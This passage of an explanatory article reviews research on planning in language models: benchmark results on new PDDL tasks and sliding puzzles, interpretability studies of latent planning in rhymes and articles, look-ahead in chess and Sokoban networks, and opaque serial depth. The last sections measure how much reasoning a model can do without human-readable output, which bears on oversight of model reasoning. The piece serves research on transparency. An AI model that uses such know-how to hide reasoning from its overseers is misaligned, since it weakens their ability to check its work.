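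Kambhampati also wrote that more training on planning problems might raise the scores, but would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. If so, a high score on familiar problems can't refute him. A fair test needs new problems, preferably with the names removed as well.

### 360 new problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran such a test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many were far harder than the 2023 tasks, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 steps.

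The models had no tools and one attempt per task. The prompt contained the domain and the task in PDDL, worked examples from two other domains and a short checklist, which included the rule that each action must be possible when it happens. The validator VAL checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues gave three classical planners up to 30 minutes per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition. They then repeated the test with every action, fact and object renamed to a random string.

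| System | Solved, original names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 performed much as GPT-4 had in 2023. It solved a few tasks, but none once the names were removed. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1. Corrêa and colleagues think this is likely because OpenAI trained GPT-5 for reasoning.

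Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead of 11 tasks over the planners is small and varies by domain. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts, and 44 in Childsnack, which is about making and serving sandwiches to children with allergies. The best planner solved 38 and 31. Plans in both domains repeat the same few actions many times. In Rovers, where several planetary rovers share the work of collecting samples and sending back data, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 16 tasks and LAMA solved 34. Chance also affects the results because each model gets one attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery tasks in the Transport domain with random names than with real ones, probably by chance, since random names are unlikely to have helped. The overall lead could easily shrink or grow in a second run.

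The results with random names are more relevant to Kambhampati's argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer problems with random names, GPT-5 about 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 about 41% fewer. So meaningful names still help, and help some models a lot, but performance no longer collapses without them as it did in 2023.

However, Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning, which Google makes available to users, and found that the model often recognised a domain despite the random names. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the grid and the moves. It consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In the domains it recognised, it could have drawn on similar problems in its training data.

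Gemini 3.1 Pro's count of solved tasks fell by seven in the four domains it recognised, from 104 to 97, and by seven in the four it didn't, from 141 to 134. If recognition had kept the score up, the unrecognised domains should have suffered more. This is evidence against a simple retrieval account, though it comes from only one model and a modest number of tasks.

The model may still have retrieved a general method rather than a complete plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This well-known method always works and needs almost no search. In the three-block example, it gives exactly the six actions listed above. But no stored plan exists for a new task with a few hundred blocks, so the model also had to apply the method to that task and keep track of the blocks through a very long sequence of actions. That seems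 to count as planning, although it is easier than solving a problem for which no method is known.

The benchmark favoured such recipes because it counted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. Classical planners also never return an invalid plan, whereas a model's answer is of little use until it has been checked.

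The models also need far more computing resources than the planners. The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-card memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues put the models' energy use orders of magnitude above the planners'. A planner remains the sensible choice for problems already written in PDDL. The models' scores matter because they come from general-purpose systems not built for planning.

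### The sliding puzzle

The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. No position needs more than 31 moves, and a search program can solve any of them quickly.

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested four models without tools on 50 random sliding-tile puzzles. GPT-5 did best, but its score depended heavily on the prompt. It solved 8% of the puzzles with only the rules, 22% with three worked examples, and 30% when the examples demonstrated a simple search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle under one of the three prompts and none under the other two. It usually failed by losing track of the board and making an invalid move, such as sliding a tile that was not next to the gap.

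The models scored higher when Schepanowski and Ling let them resume from the last valid position up to three times, told them what had gone wrong and revealed how many moves the shortest solution needed. With this help, GPT-5 solved 68%. Its successful attempts took 24 minutes and about 75,000 tokens on average, and used 49 moves where 21 would have been enough. Because code outside the model was now finding its errors, only the first-attempt scores measure unaided planning.

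Schepanowski and Ling then tried to keep the models from losing track. At each turn, code showed the model the current board, the valid moves and the move it had just made. The model picked a move and the code carried it out, for up to 50 moves. The run ended early if the model returned to an earlier position. No model solved a single puzzle. GPT-5 looped every time. GPT-5-mini usually used all 50 moves, and averaged about 47 valid moves per puzzle for roughly six moves' worth of progress.

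Schepanowski and Ling take this as evidence of weak planning even when the model no longer has to track the board. They are partly right, because a model that found a shortest solution at every turn would get one move closer each time and could never loop. But in the earlier test the model could work out a whole solution and write it down. Here it had to start again at every move, because the code passed on the board and the last move but not the plan. Even a small chance of a bad move at each fresh start adds up over 20 moves, and taking back a bad move counted as a loop. The zero result therefore reflects splitting the plan into separate calls as much as it reflects weak planning, and the scaffold made the model perform worse.

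### Two abilities

Perhaps "planning" covers more than one skill, and models have improved at only some of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, using 1,040 questions of eight types about formal planning problems. Some questions concern single steps. In the tower example, such a question might be which actions are possible at the start (only unstacking C from A and picking up B). Others concern the whole space of possible states, such as which facts can never become true, or which fact must become true at some point in every plan.

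Huang and colleagues used a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. In the simplest version there is a single ability, θ, and a question has a single difficulty, b. The chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. In the version that fitted best without needless complexity, there are two abilities and the chances multiply:

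P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

If a model has a 95% chance of passing on the first ability and a 20% chance on the second, its overall chance is 19%, and perfecting the first ability raises that only to 20%. A version that let strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other fitted the data only slightly better than a version with a single ability.

Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning, which covers what is possible now and what each action changes, and structural enumeration, which covers what can be reached at all. Operational reasoning was much better in larger models and in models that wrote out their reasoning. Structural enumeration improved little with model size, written reasoning, or a scaffold with scratch files for tracking a search.

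The weakness was clearest when the models had to produce an answer themselves. Models with written reasoning were right 63% of the time when asked whether a given action could ever become possible, compared with about 50% for guessing. They were right about 3% of the time when asked to name an action that could never become possible. When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, correct list of what was reachable, its score on questions about reachable facts rose from 57% to 70%, which suggests that part of its difficulty was in producing such a list.

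Huang and colleagues tested only models with public weights, of up to 27 billion parameters, and they accept that larger commercial systems may differ. Their finding is compatible with the results of Corrêa and colleagues. Someone who clears all the blocks onto the table doesn't need to work out which arrangements are impossible. They need only accurate steps and a decent method, which depend mainly on operational reasoning. Structural enumeration should matter more for finding a shortest plan or proving that none exists. The 8-puzzle fits this division less well, because Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed there by making invalid moves, which is a failure of operational reasoning.

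### Task, model or effort?

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on both the competition tasks and the sliding puzzle, so a difference between models can't explain why the results differ so much. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 45% of the competition tasks and at most 2% of the puzzles. The task must account for much of this gap. In the 8-puzzle, a tile that is already in place often has to move again to let another one through, so a model can't solve one part and then leave it alone. Sokoban is similar because a badly pushed box can permanently block the rest of the puzzle. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for the best planner, even though Gemini had a large lead over GPT-5 elsewhere.

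The change since 2023 is mostly due to the models. GPT-4 never got above 9% on the old disguised Blocksworld problems, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of them with no scaffold, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Those problems have been public for years, so some may be in the training data. This is much less of a concern for the 360 new tasks.

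In the same experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 33% of the disguised Blocksworld problems and averaged 28% across four sets of planning problems, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older OpenAI model, averaged 77%. The gap is more likely due to reasoning effort than to OpenAI's models having become so much worse at planning. Developers can set how long such models reason before answering, and GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no reasoning. The marking may also have contributed, because La Malfa and colleagues had a language model compare each plan with a reference answer, and such a judge can reject a valid plan that differs from the reference. But Gemini 3 Flash did very well with the same judge.

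The amount of reasoning mattered in the competition tasks too. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens, and this apparently made up for the lack of meaningful names. A low score from a single setting is therefore weak evidence that a model can't plan, especially if nobody reports the token limit.

### Plans worked out in writing

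GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the Gemini models all wrote out long reasoning before giving a plan. Their scores are evidence of unaided planning, because no code split the problem or compared alternatives for them. This doesn't extend to latent planning, because a model that writes 60,000 tokens can use its written reasoning to try a sequence of moves, notice that a block is in the way and go back.

GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length by default, solved 20 of the 360 tasks when the prompt asked for only the plan. The contrast with GPT-5 suggests that writing out its reasoning contributes much to GPT-5's performance. But the two models differ in other ways too, so isolating the effect of the writing would require testing the same model with and without it.

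## Does a model plan ahead before it writes anything down?

Some language models plan ahead over short distances. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, can pick the last word of a rhyming line before it writes the rest. In one study, the largest Qwen-3 model tested, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, writes "an" because it plans to write "accountant" next. In both cases the plan exists only in the model's activations. The plans that researchers have found in activations reach a few words ahead, and many models seem to write without them.

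### Reading a future word is not enough

One way to look for latent planning is to train a probe, a small program that takes a model's activations at one point in a text and predicts something about what comes later, such as the word five places on. If the probe is often right, the activations contained information about the later text, but this does not by itself show that the model was planning.

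*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains why a model isn't necessarily planning when a probe can predict its later words. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict the 12 while the model is still writing the 6. But the model only has to add two each time, so it never needs to look ahead. Probes can also pick up information that a network holds but does not use. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) adds that the information may be there because it helps to predict the current word.

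Hanna and Ameisen therefore speak of latent planning only if the model has an internal representation that meets two conditions.

1. The representation causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later, beyond the next token. They call this forward planning.
2. The same representation causes the model to write text that prepares for that word. They call this backward planning.

A model completing the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and if researchers remove that representation, the model may no longer write "Austin". That meets the first condition. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation did not shape the words in between and does not count as a plan.

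The second condition connects this research to planning in the ordinary sense. The actions in this case are the words that lead up to the target.

### Finding features and switching them off

Testing either condition requires changing something inside the model. But a single number in the activations is usually used in many unrelated computations, so changing it disturbs all of them. Hanna and Ameisen, like the Anthropic researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, avoid this problem in three steps.

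1. They train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate parts of the model. Training pushes the transcoder to keep most of its units at zero on any given text, so that each unit tends to respond to one recognisable thing. These units are called features.
2. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. A feature that responds to accounting and raises the probability of "accountant" gets the label "accountant".
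3. They change the feature in the original model and let the model continue. They can set it to zero, push it below zero, multiply it, or add a feature from another text.

If the model stops writing "accountant" when the feature is turned off, the feature helped cause the word. If the words before it also change in a way that suits the new ending, the feature meets the second condition too.

The transcoder only approximates the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The third step guards against some of the transcoder's errors because it shows what the real model does. But researchers often have to push a feature far beyond its normal strength to get an effect, and the model may then behave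 abnormally.

### The rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated both. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both features and added one for "green" from another poem, "green" became a likely ending. The same intervention had no effect at any other position in the text.

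For the second condition, they traced what had led the model to write "like" in the middle of the line. It was partly the "rabbit" feature, which activated features for comparisons. The line ending in "habit" needed no comparison and does not contain one.

They then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line on the added word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". The model's own second line ended in "night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the meadow prepares for the last word. Other successes are less convincing, such as a line about a bot named Claude that became "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing prepares for the last word.

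Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. Either the transcoder missed such features in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, since Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen applied the method to five Qwen-3 models that anyone can download, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They began with a much easier task than poetry, in which the model must complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The article comes before the noun but depends on it, so a model that hasn't already selected the noun can't reliably choose the right article.

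"A" is more common than "an" in English, and all five models did well when "a" was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time. Among the other three, the share of correct "an" answers rose with size, but it passed 80% only in the 14-billion-parameter model.

A second task shows that the smaller models could work out an answer without using it to choose the verb that comes before it. The prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the right continuation is "is 1". Models below 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

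Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned noun that were active before the models wrote "a" or "an". In the cases a model got right, setting these features to zero made it worse at choosing "an". In the cases it got wrong, multiplying them by five made it much better at choosing "an". Neither change had much effect where the correct answer was "a". This would make sense if "a" is the default and the plan is needed only to override it. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

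One of two simpler explanations is that the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, because the two so often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying the feature again while holding all the model's other features fixed, and most of the effect disappeared. The feature therefore acts largely through other features, including some that represent "say a or an".

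The model might instead treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is harder to rule out, but the models also planned in the dog example, and a model is unlikely to store "is 1 dog left" as a single unit.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed the task, yet they had the same kind of features, and amplifying those features worked in these models too. Far fewer of the features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. The mechanism seems to exist in these models but doesn't switch on reliably. The results were weaker in a Spanish version of the task, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la". The features in that version responded to the English word for the noun, which has no gender.

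### Why the couplets came out differently

Qwen-3 can also write couplets, though the 14-billion-parameter model mostly did so without planning ahead. Given 985 first lines, it rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

According to Hanna and Ameisen, the model writes most of the second line without planning a particular ending. As the line nears its end, "near end of line" features become active and draw the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it picks up the rhyming sound. That sound then influences the last word. This is roughly what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

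Hanna and Ameisen tested this by suppressing the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and adding the rhyme features from another couplet. The larger models then used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so the first condition held to some degree.

To test the second condition, they checked whether the rest of the line had adapted to the new rhyme. They took the lines the model wrote with and without the intervention and cut the last word off each. Then they let the model finish both lines while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the model had been writing towards that rhyme, the line written under the intervention should have been easier to finish with it, but the model did about equally well with either line. The intervention had changed the words in the middle, but not in a way that led up to the ending.

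The larger models showed hints of more planning. In only a small minority of couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", became active shortly before the word and seemed to steer the model toward a phrase like "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in the middle of children's stories, the larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word, though the results depended on the strength of the activation.

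So latent planning grew with size in these models, and the first condition developed before the second. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this is partly because of how models learn from text. A model that wrongly predicts "a" in training still sees the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so the penalty for failing to plan is small. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what its own output achieves, the model has to continue from the words it has already written. They think this may create more pressure to plan, but they did not test it.

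### How common is it?

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Claude's line, but the researchers found no sign of a plan. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

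They then looked at 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. Their test for planning was about as strict as Hanna and Ameisen's: suppressing a feature had to change the next token, change something in between, and remove the later target. The model planned in 13 tasks and improvised in 11, and the other 36 were unclear. In one of the 13, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the number 1 in the code because Python counts from zero. The model already represented that 1 several tokens earlier, when it wrote the comma before the sorting rule. When they suppressed the feature for the 1, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

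Nainani and colleagues found no rule for when the model planned, and it could switch between planning and improvising from one token to the next. It could also plan badly. An earlier version, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one case it had a correct and an incorrect target at the same time and followed the incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed that target, the model produced the correct formula.

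Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report the most optimistic result in *What's the plan?*, where they call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using steering instead of transcoders. They averaged a model's activations over many lines that end in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations at the end of a new first line. In all but the models worst at rhyming, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed at all.

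Maar and colleagues also checked whether the rest of the line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. For example, a model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every" and have to add "trick". All 23 models matched the original rhyme more often than chance. In a version of the "a" or "an" task, steering a model towards a different answer also changed the article before it in all 23 models.

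This is hard to reconcile with Hanna and Ameisen's negative result on couplets, though the two groups used different tests. The last word of a line can be easy to guess from the two or three words just before it, which would fit the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found. When Maar and colleagues looked more closely at one 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they found that the parts that carried the rhyme forward mattered mainly towards the end of the line.

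### Where does the plan sit?

The effect of steering also depends on where researchers intervene. Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested at the last word of the first line, but the effect was pronounced in only two of them at the line break that follows. Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in *Where's the Plan?*, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

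They first trained probes, which could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. The signal was clear in the largest model of each family. They then tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For instance, the same line might end in "fright" in the first run and "fear" in the second. If copying activations from the second run into the first makes the first run's next line end in a word like "appear", those activations carried the rhyme.

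| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 12 billion parameters | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model used the rhyme information at the line break. In the other large models, the probe could detect the rhyme there, but replacing that information changed almost nothing, which shows that a successful probe doesn't prove planning.

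In Gemma, the information moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network's layers. Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads, the parts of a network that copy information between positions in the text. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast between the models is too large to be chance. Steering with many more prompts gave the same result in the largest model of each family.

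Patching the last word of the first line is much like swapping "fright" for "fear" in the prompt. It would also affect a model that uses the first line only when it needs a rhyme, so success there, including much of the steering by Maar and colleagues, is weak evidence of a plan. An effect at the line break is better evidence because it shows that the model has carried something forward. But that could be only the sound it has to match, such as a rhyme with "fright", which the prompt imposes. The prompt did not impose "rabbit" in Claude, since other words would also have fitted.

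### How far ahead does it reach?

On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes became less accurate with each token of distance. At eight tokens, they did no better than guessing from word frequency. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similar steep decline in a task where models generated random samples.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for more foresight in models' written reasoning on larger tasks than couplets and articles. They trained probes to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the reasoning while the model was still writing it. They used 12 sets of problems and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on these tasks to make planning as likely as possible.

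One task was to say whether a digit occurs an even or an odd number of times in a list. The models solved it by counting through the list in writing. In the specially trained model, the probe's accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then jumped to 97%. In a task about whether two points lie on the same loop, the answer also became readable only after the model had written out a complete path.

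For questions about common knowledge, by contrast, the probes could often extract some information about the answer from the first few tokens. But this early signal was less accurate than the answer the same model gave when told to reply immediately without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret it as a rough guess. The probes also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, except where it could be inferred from the length of the question. Xu and colleagues describe the models' planning horizon as "myopic".

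All of this evidence comes from probes. A probe can find information that the model never uses, but this objection applies less when a probe fails. A failure suggests that the information is absent, or at least not in a form that the probe can read, and a model can't follow a plan that it doesn't represent. These models may still hold plans in some form that nobody has looked for. That seems doubtful on the counting task, where the models performed close to chance when they weren't allowed to write.

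### Networks that play chess and Sokoban

Some other kinds of network look further ahead. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally runs a search around a neural network, somewhat as LATS does with a language model. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network proposes a move in a single forward pass.

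The network handles each square of the board much as a language model handles a token, so researchers can test which squares affect its choice of move. Jenner and colleagues found that in some positions, the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. Some attention heads moved information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The probe alone would be weak evidence, but together with the interventions it makes a good case that the network uses future moves to choose the present one.

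Jenner and colleagues chose positions with a single best line of play, where looking ahead should be most useful. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line, but that this varies greatly between positions. Looking ahead also doesn't guarantee a good move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies puzzles whose solution the network "forgets", and argues that learned priors about which moves tend to be good can override the result of the look-ahead.

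Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, with no built-in search program or description of the rules. Its internal memory came to match the grid square by square. The agent used this memory to represent the moves it intended to make and their effects on the boxes, such as pushing one box up, right and then down onto a target. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent learned its own search method and its own model of the game.

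So nothing about neural networks in general rules out planning in the activations. But these two networks were trained entirely on one game with fixed rules, where looking ahead constantly helps. A language model is trained on text, where most words can be predicted quite well without knowing how the sentence ends.

### From a word to a project

The language models in these experiments were fairly small or old. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku came out in October 2024. Since latent planning increased with model size in Qwen-3, larger and newer models may well do more of it.

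It is less clear that models would plan in the same way for bigger tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found that the mechanism for articles differed from the one for couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carried a rhyme did little when the model answered questions. Models seem to learn separate tricks for situations that are common in their training text, so a better trick for rhymes would not help a model organise a week's work.

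In the carrot couplet, Claude had to hold one word for about six tokens, and nothing in between could show that the choice was wrong. Even the swimming pool errand takes several steps, and the result of one can change what the next should be. A model that planned the errand in its activations would have to represent the steps in order before taking the first, and choose the first based on the others. None of these experiments on language models tested for such a plan.

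## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

Language models can do several steps of reasoning in their activations, but far fewer than they can do in writing. On one path-finding task, GPT-5.4 could look seven steps ahead when it had to answer immediately, while models that wrote out their steps managed twenty. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can do more reasoning without writing it down than earlier models could. By one rough estimate, it can answer, with no written reasoning, half of the questions that take a person 15 to 40 minutes.

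### Why a forward pass runs out of steps

Each layer of a network works on the results of the one before. A model with 60 layers runs all 60 in order for every token, whether the token is "the" or the answer to a hard puzzle. Within each layer, it does a very large number of calculations at the same time. One run through the layers, called a forward pass, is therefore well suited to problems whose parts don't depend on each other, such as finding a name in a long document, but badly suited to long chains in which each step needs the result of the last.

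When processing a later token, the network can use the activations it computed for earlier ones, but this doesn't increase the number of steps it can perform in sequence. Within the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so no layer can build on a result that first appears in the top layer.

Writing the result down avoids this limit, because the written token enters the network at the first layer in the next forward pass, and every layer can work on it again.

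### Counting the steps

The number of layers is only a rough measure, because designers disagree about what counts as a layer and some layers do more than others. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact measure, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do between one point that people can read and the next.

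Here, one step is a set of simple operations that can happen at the same time, each taking at most two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). That makes two.
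2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies the four results by weights (one step), adds them up (two steps) and again replaces a negative result with zero (one step). That makes four.
3. The output multiplies four numbers by weights (one step) and adds them up (two steps). That makes three.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Suppose the network runs ten times, and each run starts from the output of the previous one. If people can read those outputs, the opaque serial depth is still 9, because the count restarts at each output. If the outputs are numbers that mean nothing to a reader, the opaque serial depth is 90.

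Formally, the depth of a computation is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Without the size limit, any computation would look shallow, because the circuit could be a table of every possible input and its answer. Nobody can search through all the possible circuits, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated at most 4,490 steps with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion. The bound therefore grows by a factor of only about 2.6 when the number of parameters grows by a factor of 27.

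Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a formula for an ordinary language model, using a slightly different set of basic operations:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the network holds for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. With 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 steps and doubling d adds 240, but doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Developers have mostly made models wider and let them write more, so the depth of open models has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with written reasoning whose depth was above 17,000.

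Some experimental models reason by feeding their activations back into the network instead of writing tokens. A thousand such steps would multiply the opaque serial depth in the example by a thousand, to about 5 million. By contrast, an agent that writes notes to itself for a week has the same depth as a single forward pass, as long as the notes count as readable.

Deciding what counts as readable takes judgement. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, produces a block of text by revising a draft of the whole block several times. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model if its intermediate drafts count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned them by imitating material that people can understand and nobody has since changed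 what kind of data they represent. A developer can apply this rule before training starts, but it would still count written reasoning as readable if further training had turned it into gibberish.

Widely believed conjectures in complexity theory imply that shallow circuits can't solve some problems that an ordinary program can solve in reasonable time, including planning when the results of actions are uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. However, the theory describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it doesn't establish how large a plan would fit into 11,662 steps, or whether training would teach a network to use them.

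### Newport's argument

In 2024, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued that language models would never be able to plan. He thought planning required simulating the future, and pointed to simple problems GPT-4 had failed. In one, researchers gave GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. A person can see that the 4 has to become a 6, but GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer.

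Newport blamed the architecture. Language models were "static and feedforward, incapable of recurrence or iteration", so he thought that making them larger or training them more would never enable them to do true planning. He thought a language model combined with a separate planning program could do it.

A single forward pass in an ordinary language model can't loop, so it can't spend extra steps on a hard problem, or try one change to an equation and go back to try another if the first fails. But it does have a limited number of steps, and some networks use these to represent a later word or chess move before choosing the next one.

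The larger mistake is to treat the forward pass as the whole system. As a reader commented under Newport's post, each new token goes back into the input, so there is a loop. A model that writes out its reasoning can write that the total has to rise by 14, that 14 is two sevens, and that the 4 must therefore become a 6. Each step gets its own forward pass. The network stays the same throughout, but this doesn't matter, because a chess program's code doesn't change during a game either.

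Newport's prediction was about what language models would ever do, and people use these models with the loop running, though one could fairly say that the loop belongs to the software around the network. Since that prediction, models that write out their reasoning have solved hard formal planning problems without a separate planner. In *When it Comes to AI*, Newport repeats that a deployed model "doesn't plot or plan or learn", again partly because the same unchanging network produces every word.

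### Finding the way to a target

The serial-depth argument gives an upper limit on what a model can do in one forward pass. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far models get in practice, using a puzzle whose difficulty they could increase one step at a time.

Each puzzle is a map in which several paths of equal length lead out from a starting point. The model gets a shuffled list of connections between numbered points, the start and a target at the end of one path. It has to name the first point on the way to the target, with no reasoning before the answer. For example:

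- The connections are 14–8, 5–12, 3–7, 5–9, 12–3 and 9–14.
- The start is 5 and the target is 8.

The answer is 9, because 8 connects to 14, 14 to 9, and 9 to 5. Nothing near the start distinguishes 9 from 12, so the model has to follow a whole path to do better than guessing. This puzzle counts as three steps.

| Model | Preparation | Most steps solved better than by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 1.6 million parameters | Trained on these puzzles only | 3 |
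| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Extra training on the puzzles | 3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Extra training on the puzzles | 4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Extra training on the puzzles | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Extra training on the puzzles | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The standard for success was lenient. A model passed at a given number of steps if, for at least one number of paths, it beat guessing by more than luck could explain. GPT-5.4 solved about 42% of six-step puzzles with ten paths, compared with 10% for guessing.

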